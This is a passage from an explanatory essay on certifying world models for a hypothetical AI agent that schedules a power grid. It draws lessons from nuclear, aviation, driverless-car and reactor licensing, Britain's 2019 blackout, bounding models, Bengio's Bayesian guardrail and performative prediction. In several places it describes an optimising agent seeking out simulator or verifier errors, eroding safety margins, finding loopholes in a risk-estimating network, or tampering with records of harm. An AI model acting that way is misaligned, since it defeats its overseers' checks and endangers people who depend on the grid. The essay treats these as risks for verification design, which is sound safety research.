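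Certifying a new design would have meant extending that evidence further. Congress asked for advice on whether applying QMU to a proposed replacement warhead could make a return to testing less likely. Work on the warhead stopped in 2008 under that year's spending law, so the laboratories never had to certify it without a test.

Nobody outside the laboratories can say how accurate the annual assessments are. The directors' letters show that they were confident, but only a nuclear explosion would show whether they were right.

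### Aircraft seats and driverless cars

Aviation regulators let manufacturers use simulation for much less. Under US rules for large aircraft, a new type of seat has to protect a dummy in two crash tests on a sled, one mainly downwards at 14 times the force of gravity and one mainly forwards at 16 times. A manufacturer may use analysis instead, but only if it is based on such tests of a similar seat. In practice, engineers use simulation to find the worst-case version of a seat to test on the sled, or to show that a modest change to a tested seat has not made it less safe. They extrapolate only from one seat to a similar one, and if there is any doubt, they can run another sled test, which costs little compared with an aircraft.

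Driverless cars need more simulation, because no test programme could cover every situation on the road. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use simulation alongside track and road tests, but approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests, including one in which a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h and another in which a cyclist crosses at 15 km/h. The manufacturer declares the limits within which its system works, and the authority then chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacle, which makes it harder to tune a car to pass a known test.

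The regulation also includes principles for judging the toolchain, the set of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses. They cover the management of the simulations, the team's experience, the description of the models and their limits, the origin of the data, and verification, validation and uncertainty. The PCMM covers much of this too, but Sandia had left out the team's experience as too sensitive. How much scrutiny a tool needs depends on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system, much like model risk in V&V 40.

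Of the schemes here, this comes closest to a rating that licenses a model. Each factor is rated for quality, and comparing the ratings with the required levels determines whether the toolchain is fit for virtual testing. But the regulation doesn't define the levels, so the authority and the manufacturer have to work out what is enough. The result only sets the "envelope" in which the tool may support the assessment, and a manufacturer with a perfect toolchain still has to test the car on a track.

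The principles are weaker on extrapolation. Manufacturers must validate the toolchain on enough scenarios to show that it will perform the same way in others. This is the right requirement, but no number of scenarios can guarantee that it is met. The principles also don't address driving systems that developers train and validate in the same simulator. Such a system could have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as the agents in Ha and Schmidhuber's video game did, and the physical tests are the main protection against that.

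After approval, manufacturers must also notify the authorities of critical incidents without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the car went on sale. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the annex that contains the tests and principles, with effect from 13 April. Among other changes, it revised the annex's diagram of distances at turnings.

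The United Nations has now adopted similar rules for most of the large car markets. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved identical requirements on 24 June 2026 under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The secretary of the working party behind the rules expected them to enter into force in January 2027, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. The dates may differ because the two agreements have separate procedures.

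Manufacturers will have to show that their virtual tools meet credibility criteria. They will also have to test on tracks and roads and monitor their cars after sale. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, but the rules don't set a single numerical standard for this. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the rules but cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

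It is too early to say how well the UN approach works. Unlike the repository and the warheads, driverless cars quickly generate evidence that can be used to correct errors. About 8,000 robotaxis were running in China and the United States at the end of 2025. If a simulator models cyclists at dusk incorrectly, someone may be badly hurt, but the authorities will then have the recording and can restrict the other cars.

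### What carried the decisions

The table compares these cases with the grid agent. The errors column shows whether anything in the system tends to seek out the model's mistakes, as an optimiser does.

| System | How stable is the thing modelled? | Does anything seek out the model's errors? | Main evidence besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste repository | Salt and rock change slowly, and a rule fixes future drilling methods | No | Tests of materials, barriers, limits on the waste |
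| Nuclear weapons | Designs change little, though parts age | No | Past explosions, tests of components |
| Aircraft seats | Very stable | Only if designers tune seats in the same model | Sled tests of a similar seat |
| Driverless cars | Software and roads change | Possibly, if developers train the system in the same simulator | Track and road tests, reports from service |
| Grid agent | Physical laws are stable, but equipment and habits change | Yes, the agent's search and any attacker | Records of schedules that people chose |

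Stable physics helped in every case, and the grid has some too, since Kirchhoff's laws are at least as reliable as the slow creep of salt. But the grid's design is harder to hold fixed. EPA could hold DOE to one kind of concrete, and the weapons laboratories could keep to designs that had already been detonated in tests. A grid gains new solar farms, data centres and car chargers every month, so a certificate for its model would need renewing much more often than every five years.

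The waste and warhead cases depended heavily on the absence of an opponent, which the people involved hardly needed to mention. The drillers in EPA's scenarios hit the waste by accident, and plutonium is no more likely to take a route because DOE failed to model it. An error in the performance assessment therefore matters only as often as natural events or chance expose it, and the same is true of an error in a model of an ageing warhead. The grid agent's search through thousands of schedules removes that protection, because it can find such errors. The driverless car is the closest case to the grid agent in this respect, and the authorities required physical tests for it.

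The repository also had a large margin, whereas the grid agent would tend to use up any margin it had. Even with EPA's less favourable values, the predicted releases were more than ten times below the limits, which left room for mistakes nobody had thought of. DOE had no reason to push the releases up towards the limit, but an agent that minimises cost would, because backup power is expensive and the cheapest schedule that passes the verifier will often only just pass. The regulator could demand a margin by lowering the limit in the specification from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. But the verifier would calculate the extra safety with the same model, so the lower limit would not protect against a mechanism the model leaves out. A physical margin, such as enough backup for twice the largest loss the model predicts, would protect better, but its cost might cancel much of the agent's savings.

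EPA did not use graded ratings. It applied a list of requirements that DOE either met or did not, and Oberkampf and colleagues didn't publish the PCMM until nine years later. QMU produces a ratio, not a grade, and the PCMM's later developers wanted their scheme only to inform decisions. The European rules compare levels obtained with levels required, but only to decide whether a simulator may contribute to an approval that also depends on road tests of real cars.

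## Is it easier to validate a model that bounds outcomes than one that predicts them?

A review panel had rejected a borehole model as inadequate, but EPA relied on it because it always predicted larger releases than a better model did. A grid team could overestimate on purpose by building a bounding model, a world model that contains everything that could happen instead of predicting what will. Such a model is easier to check in some ways, because the team doesn't have to know how likely each outcome is, and the limits of the hardware can justify a bound in conditions that nobody has recorded. But if the model omits one kind of failure, it misleads the verifier as badly as a wrong prediction would, and if it includes every possible failure, the verifier may have to reject every useful plan.

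### What makes a bounding model sound

For each state of the grid $s$ and each action $a$, let $F(s,a)$ be the set of states that the real grid could reach next, and let $M(s,a)$ be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

$$F(s,a) \subseteq M(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A sound model allows everything the real grid could do, so if no plan the verifier approves can lead to a blackout in the model, none can lead to one on the real grid. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness in a similar way for simplified models. For example, an engineer might replace exact frequencies with bands, such as 49.8 to 50 hertz. The simplified model is sound if it allows every move between bands that the real grid could make.

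They propose such sets for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone could build an accurate and interpretable model of people. An accurate one, they note, would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A list of possible behaviours without probabilities is much easier to read. If any car may start charging in any half hour of the day, a million cars have $48^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible patterns. The verifier can't check them all, but to verify a limit on total demand it has to check only the worst one, in which every car starts at once.

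Something close to that pattern could occur. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, power systems professor Keith Bell (2026) wants the industry to investigate whether "smart" tariffs will make large numbers of devices switch together at the start of a pricing period. A predictive model that assumed device owners act independently would give such simultaneous switching a probability of practically zero.

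### How measurements test a bound

A single measurement can refute a bounding model. Suppose a predictive model predicts that losing a certain generator will cause a frequency drop of 0.40 hertz, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the real drop is 0.50. An error at least that large occurs about one time in 20 even if the model is right, so the measurement is only weak evidence against the model. If a bounding model allows drops of 0.30 to 0.45 hertz, the same measurement shows that it is unsound. But even a thousand measurements inside the range would not show that it is sound, because the agent may next do something that nobody has tried.

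Control engineers call this kind of test model invalidation. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, start with a model that has limits on the noise and on the error in its equations, and ask whether any noise and error within those limits could have produced the measurements. If not, the model is wrong; otherwise, the test has only failed to rule it out. Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation*, showed how a computer can answer this question efficiently for measurements taken over time. Passing the test means less when the limits are wide, since a modeller who allows enough noise can explain any measurement.

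A more recent version uses the reachable set, which contains every output that a system could produce at a given time. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains the real system's at every time step and for every test case. They cite a proof that this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety results to transfer from the model to the system. To prove safety, an engineer checks that the model's reachable set never overlaps the unsafe region (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). But nobody can compute the reachable set of a real system, so engineers use measurements in its place. Lützow and Althoff say they can check conformance for the samples they have but can't prove it in general.

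Their method looks for the smallest reachable sets that still contain every measurement. In an example with invented figures, a simple power grid model predicts that the frequency dips by 0.4 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts lost, and the team has four recordings.

| Generation lost (MW) | Predicted dip (Hz) | Measured dip (Hz) | Error (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 600 | 0.24 | 0.27 | +0.03 |
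| 800 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.04 |

The smallest range that covers all four errors runs from −0.02 to +0.04 hertz, so the team adds that range to every prediction. For a loss of 900 megawatts, the model now allows dips of 0.34 to 0.40 hertz. If the next loss of that size causes a dip of 0.43, the team has to widen the range. If it causes a dip of 0.37, the range still holds for that loss, but the team has learned nothing about a loss of 1,800 megawatts while two lines are out of service.

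A range that fits the data this closely is also likely to fail soon. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the chance that the next one falls outside the range of the previous $N$ is

$$\frac{2}{N+1},$$

which is 40% for four recordings. To reduce it to 1 in 175 million, the team would need about 350 million recordings, or 20,000 years of half hours. Researchers use a related method called scenario theory to limit how often unseen data will break a fitted set, according to *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026). Such methods normally need the new data to come from the same source as the old, which would not be true once the agent took over from human operators. A bound drawn around past data is therefore no easier to validate for rare events than a prediction.

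Reachset conformance is also the weakest of the three relations that the same paper ranks. It requires each measurement to lie in the set of values the model allows at that time, but it doesn't require the model to be able to produce the whole recorded sequence. Trace conformance does require this, and simulation conformance is stricter still. Reachset conformance is enough for a limit on how low the frequency may fall, but a limit on how long it may stay low could need a stronger relation.

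A bound is more trustworthy when something besides past data supports it. A power station producing 1,400 megawatts can't suddenly lose more than 1,400, and a million car chargers rated at 7 kilowatts each can't draw more than 7 gigawatts. Both limits would hold even in a heatwave worse than any on record. Engineers can also combine reachset-conformant models of a system's parts into a model of the whole. For the grid, each part's model would presumably have to cover everything the other parts might do to it, including the voltages of a blackout.

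### Cautious assumptions in reactor licensing

Reactor owners have long used deliberately pessimistic models. If a large pipe breaks, the reactor loses cooling water, and emergency pumps have to stop the metal around the fuel from overheating. US rules limit the metal's temperature to 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. Owners calculate this temperature rather than measure it by breaking a pipe in a working power station.

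In 1974 US regulators prescribed how to calculate an upper bound on temperature in a nuclear reactor accident. *Appendix K to Part 50* of the federal regulations (eCFR) requires owners to assume, for example, that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard figures for radioactive decay. Each such assumption raises the calculated temperature. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that the methods were highly conservative and that real temperatures would be much lower. It had confirmed this through years of research into what happens in such accidents, so the evidence that the methods gave a bound came from learning to predict the accidents themselves.

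Even then, the size of the margin was hard to establish. Engineers at the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering wrote in *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance* that nobody had quantified how conservative the licensing model was. They also thought the model was unsuitable for showing what would actually happen.

An assumption that is cautious for one safety check can be unsafe for another. When steam from the broken pipe fills the containment building, an analyst checking that the building will hold should overestimate the pressure. But in a pressurised-water reactor, higher pressure in the building helps water refill the core, so an analyst checking the fuel temperature should underestimate it. Appendix K therefore requires a separate, low estimate of the pressure for the cooling calculation. Similarly, on the grid, the cautious assumption is high demand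 when checking for overloaded lines and low demand when checking for excessive voltage, which was involved in the 2025 Iberian blackout. A set that includes both extremes solves this problem, provided that the verifier also checks the values in between.

In the 1980s the NRC proposed letting companies relax some of the conservatism if NRC staff approved their statistical analysis, and since 1988 plant owners have had an alternative to Appendix K. The rule in the eCFR lets them calculate the accident realistically if they add the uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" of staying within the limits, which engineers usually take to mean 95%. An NRC guide lists acceptable models for these calculations, but owners still have to justify them for each plant.

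Many of these analyses use a rule that goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks. The analyst draws every uncertain input at random from its range, runs the simulation, and repeats this 59 times. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of all possible runs would stay under. The chance that at least one of the 59 exceeds it is

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.951.$$

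The highest temperature from the 59 runs is therefore an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. With 58 runs the confidence is just under 95%. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of their distributions. If the analyst must bound three quantities at once, such as temperature, corrosion and hydrogen, the usual extension of the rule requires 124 runs.

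But all 59 runs use the same equations. If the program leaves out a way for steam to block the cooling water, every run leaves it out. The inputs are also only as good as the ranges the analyst chose for them. To deal with errors in the equations, engineers have to compare the program with experiments and add an allowance for the differences, and whether that allowance is adequate depends on how closely the experiments resemble the accident.

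For the grid agent, the team could simulate 30,000 years with randomly drawn weather, faults and demand. If no blackouts occurred, the team could be 95% confident that the blackout risk in the model was below 1 in 10,000 a year. Sampling can therefore handle uncertain inputs with a feasible amount of computation, but the team still needs another way to validate the equations.

### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

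Britain's rule for protecting its grid against sudden losses works like a simple bounding model. It requires the system operator to hold enough backup for the largest loss that a single credible fault could cause, and doesn't forecast which power stations will fail. On 9 August 2019 the largest such loss was the 969 megawatts exported by a group of generators near Saltend, and the operator held backup for 1,000 megawatts.

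At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, but generators had started to disconnect. The figures come from Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

| When | What stopped generating | Loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Within about a second | Small local generators that reacted to the disturbance in voltage | 150 |
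| Within about a second | Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 |
| Within about a second | A steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 |
| In the following seconds | Small local generators that reacted to the speed of the fall in frequency | 350–430 |
| After about a minute | A gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 |
| When the frequency reached 49 Hz | More small generators, net of customers who also disconnected | 200 |

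Backup power stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz and the frequency began to recover. Then the gas turbine shut down, and the total loss grew to at least 1,990 megawatts, about twice what the operator had backup for. When the frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, relays automatically cut off 892 megawatts of demand, which left 1.15 million customers without power. Supplies were back within 45 minutes, but the railways cancelled 371 services and cut short or altered 220 more.

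Ofgem found that the operator had no duty to cover the loss of two large power stations at nearly the same time. The rule looks reasonable if stations fail independently, because two stations that each fail once a year at random moments would fail in the same second about once in 30 million years. But Ofgem's preliminary view was that the disturbance from the lightning set off the failures at both Little Barford and Hornsea 1.

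The rule was also inadequate for the loss it was meant to cover. Ofgem calculated that if a fault had disconnected the Saltend generators that day, the loss the operator had prepared for, small local generators would have disconnected too, bringing the total to at least 1,600 megawatts. The operator's internal policy was to cover such extra losses only when the risk was high, such as in bad weather, or when it seemed economic. It also couldn't see the small generators' output directly. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) reports that about 2 gigawatts each of wind and solar power were invisible to the operator that afternoon.

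Other parts of the calculation were also optimistic. Power stations and batteries with contracts to respond within ten seconds delivered 17% less than they should have, although Ofgem doubted that full delivery would have prevented the power cut. The operator had used eight events from 2016 and 2017 to build its model of how demand slows a fall in frequency. When relays disconnected 892 megawatts of demand, they also disconnected roughly 550 megawatts of small generators, so the net load on the grid fell by only about 350 megawatts.

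Britain has since combined its bound with estimates of probability. NESO, which now operates the system, covers any loss of a single large unit but not every simultaneous loss, because that would double its spending on the fastest type of backup. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem sent NESO's latest plan back, mainly because it wanted more detail about the assumptions. Bell thought the plan's general approach was sound but wanted clearer evidence that the simulations reproduce a wide range of real events.

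NESO supplied more evidence, and Ofgem approved the plan in May 2026. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), NESO calculates that another 200 megawatts of fast backup will cut the risk of the frequency dropping below 49.2 hertz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23 years. NESO says it set the likelihood of simultaneous losses conservatively because data on them are limited. The probabilities of events outside the bound therefore depend on another cautious assumption that is just as hard to check.

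### Cautious but plausible theories

The operator in 2019 had one account of how losses happen. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose that a safety system should keep many theories of the world and use the one that predicts the most harm among those the evidence still supports. They compare this to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. That member may lose a vote, but if the committee always accepts the highest estimate of harm, the true risk can't be higher than that estimate.

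Members of the committee aren't equally credible, so the system gives each theory a weight. It starts with a prior, the weight before any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule as measurements arrive. It then ranks the theories by weight. A theory stays in the plausible set if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays in the set, and

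$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau_i).$$

Suppose the grid agent proposes a plan and the system has three theories about how steam plants respond when the frequency falls.

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the plan causes a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| They respond quickly | 0.90 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| They respond slowly | 0.09 | 1 in 100,000 |
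| They don't respond | 0.01 | 1 in 50 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the theory that they don't respond drops out, and the bound is 1 in 100,000. This is less cautious than averaging over all three theories, which gives about 1 in 5,000. With $\alpha = 0.005$, all three theories stay in and the bound is 1 in 50, so the verifier rejects the plan. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence and gave the true theory a prior of 10% would need an $\alpha$ below 0.005.

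Unlike average validation error, the inequality holds at every step and for every action, so it applies even if an optimiser picked the action or the past data are unrepresentative. But it requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. If every theory on the list had included the assumption that steam plants respond, as the western American planners' database did in 1996, no choice of $\alpha$ would have helped.

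Bengio and colleagues also consider the case where the data are independent and identically distributed but the list of theories doesn't include the true one. The weights then concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, as measured on the data. For a grid, those are the theories that best describe ordinary half hours, and they may be quite wrong about a collapse.

The required caution also grows quickly. If half of the grid agent's limit goes to the risk that the bound fails, $\delta$ is 1 in 20,000. A detailed theory of a national grid might reasonably start with a prior of one in a million, and $\alpha$ would then have to be below 1 in 20 billion. The set would include theories that almost nobody believes, and nearly any plan would probably lead to a blackout under at least one of them.

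Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small game. In each episode, an agent chose among 10 actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The system considered 1,024 possible reward rules, which by design included the true one. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small $\alpha$ led to few explosions but little reward, because the system rejected almost every action. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the system rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that averaged over the possible rules.

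They list several unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the weights for realistic theories, and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the neural network that would estimate the risk. Another difficulty is that a theory of harm and a theory of *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2025 by Bengio and several of the same researchers, gives the approach a larger role. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. The proposal is a research programme, and it still needs a list of theories that includes a good enough one.

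### When a bound rules out nothing

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It takes the largest product of any theory's weight and that theory's estimate of harm, then divides it by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. In the steam-plant example, the largest product is 0.01 × 1/50, or 0.0002. With a $\delta$ of 0.05 and a prior of 10%, the bound is 4%. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, it is 400%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%.

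Sets of outcomes become vacuous in a different way. If a model allows a million cars to start charging at the same moment, a safe plan needs 7 gigawatts of spare power for that moment. That is seven times the backup Britain held in 2019, so the verifier would reject every affordable plan.

Bounds also widen over time, because each step adds new uncertainty to what is already there. If each swing of the grid is $r$ times as large as the one before, and each adds an error of up to $w$, then after $k$ swings the error can be as large as

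$$w\,\frac{r^k-1}{r-1}.$$

On a stable grid whose swings shrink by 20% each time, the error never exceeds $5w$. In the 1996 break-up, each swing was about 60% larger than the last. At that rate, the error reaches about $180w$ after ten swings. A bound that is tight on ordinary days can therefore be too loose to use near a collapse, when the regulator needs it most.

The team could narrow the set with data, or change the hardware so that fewer patterns are possible. Bell suggests small random delays on devices that respond to tariffs. If every charger had a built-in random delay, the model could safely leave out the pattern in which all cars start charging at once, though someone would have to check that the delays work.

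A vacuous bound fails safely, because the verifier approves no plans and human operators keep control of the grid. Engineers will also notice it at once, whereas they may not notice an unsound bound until there is a blackout. The pressure on them is therefore to narrow the bound. If the verifier rejects every plan, they will look for outcomes to remove from the model, and they can stop as soon as enough plans pass. A regulator should want to see every outcome they removed and why.

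### Rewriting the ratings for a bounding model

The PCMM's criteria suit models built to predict accurately. A range of car owners' behaviour with no theory behind it would score 0 on the physics element, even though a range that covers everything the chargers can physically do may be the most trustworthy part of the model. Solution verification requires a team to show that numerical errors are small, but a bounding model can tolerate large errors if the team widens the set of outcomes to account for them. The table lists what level 3 might require for bounding models.

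| Element | Level 3 for a bounding model |
|---|---|
| Representation | List everything the model leaves out, and show that its sets still cover the effects |
| Physics | Derive each limit from a physical law or a hardware rating that someone has inspected, not only from past data |
| Code verification | Show that the computed set always contains the exact one, for instance by rounding outwards |
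| Solution verification | Calculate a limit on the numerical error, and add it to the set |
| Validation | Have independent groups search for real events outside the set, including under the agent's own plans |
| Uncertainty | Cover failures with a shared cause, and show for each output which direction is the cautious one |

Code verification would matter more than it does in the PCMM, where a team rated 1 for code verification can still earn a 3 for validation. A bug that drops part of the set of possible outcomes can make a dangerous plan pass, and comparing the model with what happens on ordinary days would seldom reveal the bug. A stricter cap would make sense, such as a validation rating no higher than the code verification rating.

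The profile would also need to report how wide the sets are, for example as the share of the human operators' past schedules that the verifier would have approved. Otherwise, a team could raise its other ratings by widening every range until the model was useless. Width shouldn't count towards credibility, though, because a model that allows everything is still sound.

By these criteria, Britain's 2019 rule would have scored poorly for representation, because it usually left out the small generators, and for uncertainty, because it ignored failures with a shared cause. For validation, one real event outside the set should reduce the rating to 0 until the team has explained it and looked for similar ones. Hornsea 1 had produced such an event. Its developer's simulations had shown voltage control problems only at the full planned output of 1,200 megawatts, but the same instability appeared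 at about two-thirds of that, ten minutes before the lightning struck. The instability caused no loss of power that time, and the developer identified it only when investigating the power cut.

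## What if acting on the model changes the world it describes?

The grid team can validate its model only with records from before the agent took over. Afterwards, car owners, traders and attackers can respond to the agent, and the grid may no longer behave as it did in the records, so the earlier validation loses some of its value. This can happen even if an optimiser doesn't seek out rare conditions, because a familiar schedule can have a new effect once people have changed their habits. The model can also look accurate after deployment only because people acted on its predictions. Regulators can reduce both problems by keeping the model's influence small and collecting new measurements as its use grows, but these steps aren't enough to show a failure rate of 1 in 175 million.

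### How a forecast can create a new peak

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. One of their examples is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They describe such effects with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters $\theta$. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every model.

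Suppose a grid operator publishes a forecast, $\theta$, of demand at 3 a.m., and that electricity is cheap when the forecast is low. Demand at that hour has always been 20 gigawatts, compared with an evening peak of 30. Then car owners install chargers that follow the forecast. For every gigawatt by which it falls short of 30, they add $\lambda$ gigawatts of charging, so the actual demand is

$$y(\theta) = 20 + \lambda \max(0,\ 30-\theta).$$

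If $\lambda$ is 1.5, a forecast of 20 gigawatts leads to 15 gigawatts of charging, or about 2.1 million cars at 7 kilowatts each. Demand reaches 35 gigawatts, above the evening peak. The forecast, which was exactly right on every night in the archive, is wrong by 15 gigawatts on the first night that chargers use it.

The figures are invented, but the effect is plausible. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) used charging sessions from a real pilot to simulate owners waiting for a cheaper rate that began at midnight. So many cars started charging at once that on several days of one week the new peak was well above the peak without the cheaper rate.

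### When retraining settles down

The operator will probably respond by retraining, which here means using last night's demand as tonight's forecast. Whether this works depends on $\lambda$.

| Night | Forecast, $\lambda=0.5$ | Demand | Forecast, $\lambda=1.5$ | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.5 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 23.75 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 23.75 | 23.1 | 35 | 20 |

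With the weaker response, the forecast approaches 23.3 gigawatts, where it matches demand, but with the stronger one it alternates forever between 20 and 35 gigawatts.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a distribution map $\lambda$-sensitive (in this notation) if changing the model's parameters by some distance moves the data by at most $\lambda$ times that distance. The other two quantities describe the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises. Its strong convexity, $\gamma$, is a lower limit on how sharply it curves, and its smoothness, $\beta$, is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes with the model or the data. Retraining two different models brings them to within $\lambda\beta/\gamma$ times their original distance, so repeated retraining converges to a single model if

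$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the threshold is 1, as in the table.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so no forecast can match the outcome it produces. Chargers that all switch on below a set price could behave similarly.

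A model is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model, once deployed, would have a smaller error on the data it produced. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and each 10 points by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds 2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which makes the true chance 75% as well. The optimal forecast is 83%, which raises the true chance only to 77%. This forecast overstates the true chance, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

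A developer who picks models by their error after deployment may favour one that makes the world more predictable, whether or not that benefits anyone. Stable and optimal models are close together when the world's sensitivity to the deployed model is low, but neither stability nor optimality is a measure of safety.

### Older arguments from economics and banking

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976. Economists were using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies, but Lucas pointed out that those relationships reflected decisions people had made under the old policies. Estrella and Fuhrer, at the US Federal Reserve, explain that people who look ahead should revise their forecasts of policy when they see policymakers change their behaviour. For example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high,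 but if a government raised inflation on purpose, people would come to expect it and the relationship would break down. Some Keynesian economists doubted that this explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, although the logic is hard to fault.

Lucas also argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to whether it can evaluate a new policy. Similarly, a grid model's excellent record on ordinary half hours might be unrelated to whether it can evaluate a new policy for running the grid. A world model of the form $m(s,a)$ takes the state and the action as inputs, but not the agent's policy. It can therefore represent how people react to one action, but not how they react to the agent's habits, unless the state includes what people have come to expect.

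Banks provide a case in which many firms used similar models. Regulators set capital requirements using value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. In *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), Daníelsson objected that the models treat financial risk like the weather, which a forecast does not change. During the Russian crisis of 1998, prices swung much more widely, and many banks reached their risk limits. Because they had similar models and often similar limits, they sold the same kinds of assets, which made prices swing further. He describes the crash of 1987 similarly, though regulation played no direct part in it. Many investors had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy of trading futures to limit losses, and they all tried to make the same trades. He concludes that a risk model "breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

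Daníelsson also tested standard models on daily prices of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, with about 2,500 forecasts for each series. He divided the number of losses beyond the forecast by the number expected, so a perfect model would score 1. He considered 0.8 to 1.2 acceptable, but scores for one common type of model ranged from 0.37 to 2.18. These results show that the models were inaccurate, but they don't show that banks' use of them moved the market. The evidence for that effect is his reading of the two crises and some theoretical work, which is suggestive but doesn't establish how much of the damage the models caused.

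*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that treating risk as external is usually harmless in routine supervision of individual firms, but seriously misleads an authority about how the whole system behaves under stress. For the grid, this suggests that feedback may matter little on most days, and that a regulator shouldn't make every company that controls batteries or chargers use the same approved model, because they could then all react to a disturbance in the same way.

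### Predictions that doctors make come true

A medical model can harm patients and still pass the usual checks after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with a certain end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy would have helped these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

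Suppose a model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and half the patients have fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 40% of these patients survive six months, compared with 70% of the others. If doctors use the model to withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival falls to 25%. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Here it rises from 0.65 to 0.73, so the model looks better because its use has killed people. The AUC can also rise when using the model helps patients, for example if a hospital stops giving a harmful treatment to low-risk patients and their survival improves.

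A calibration check, which compares the predicted rate with the actual one, would have revealed the problem, because the model predicted 40% survival and only 25% of patients survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their simple setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. Unchanged accuracy after deployment is therefore not a sign of success for models like these.

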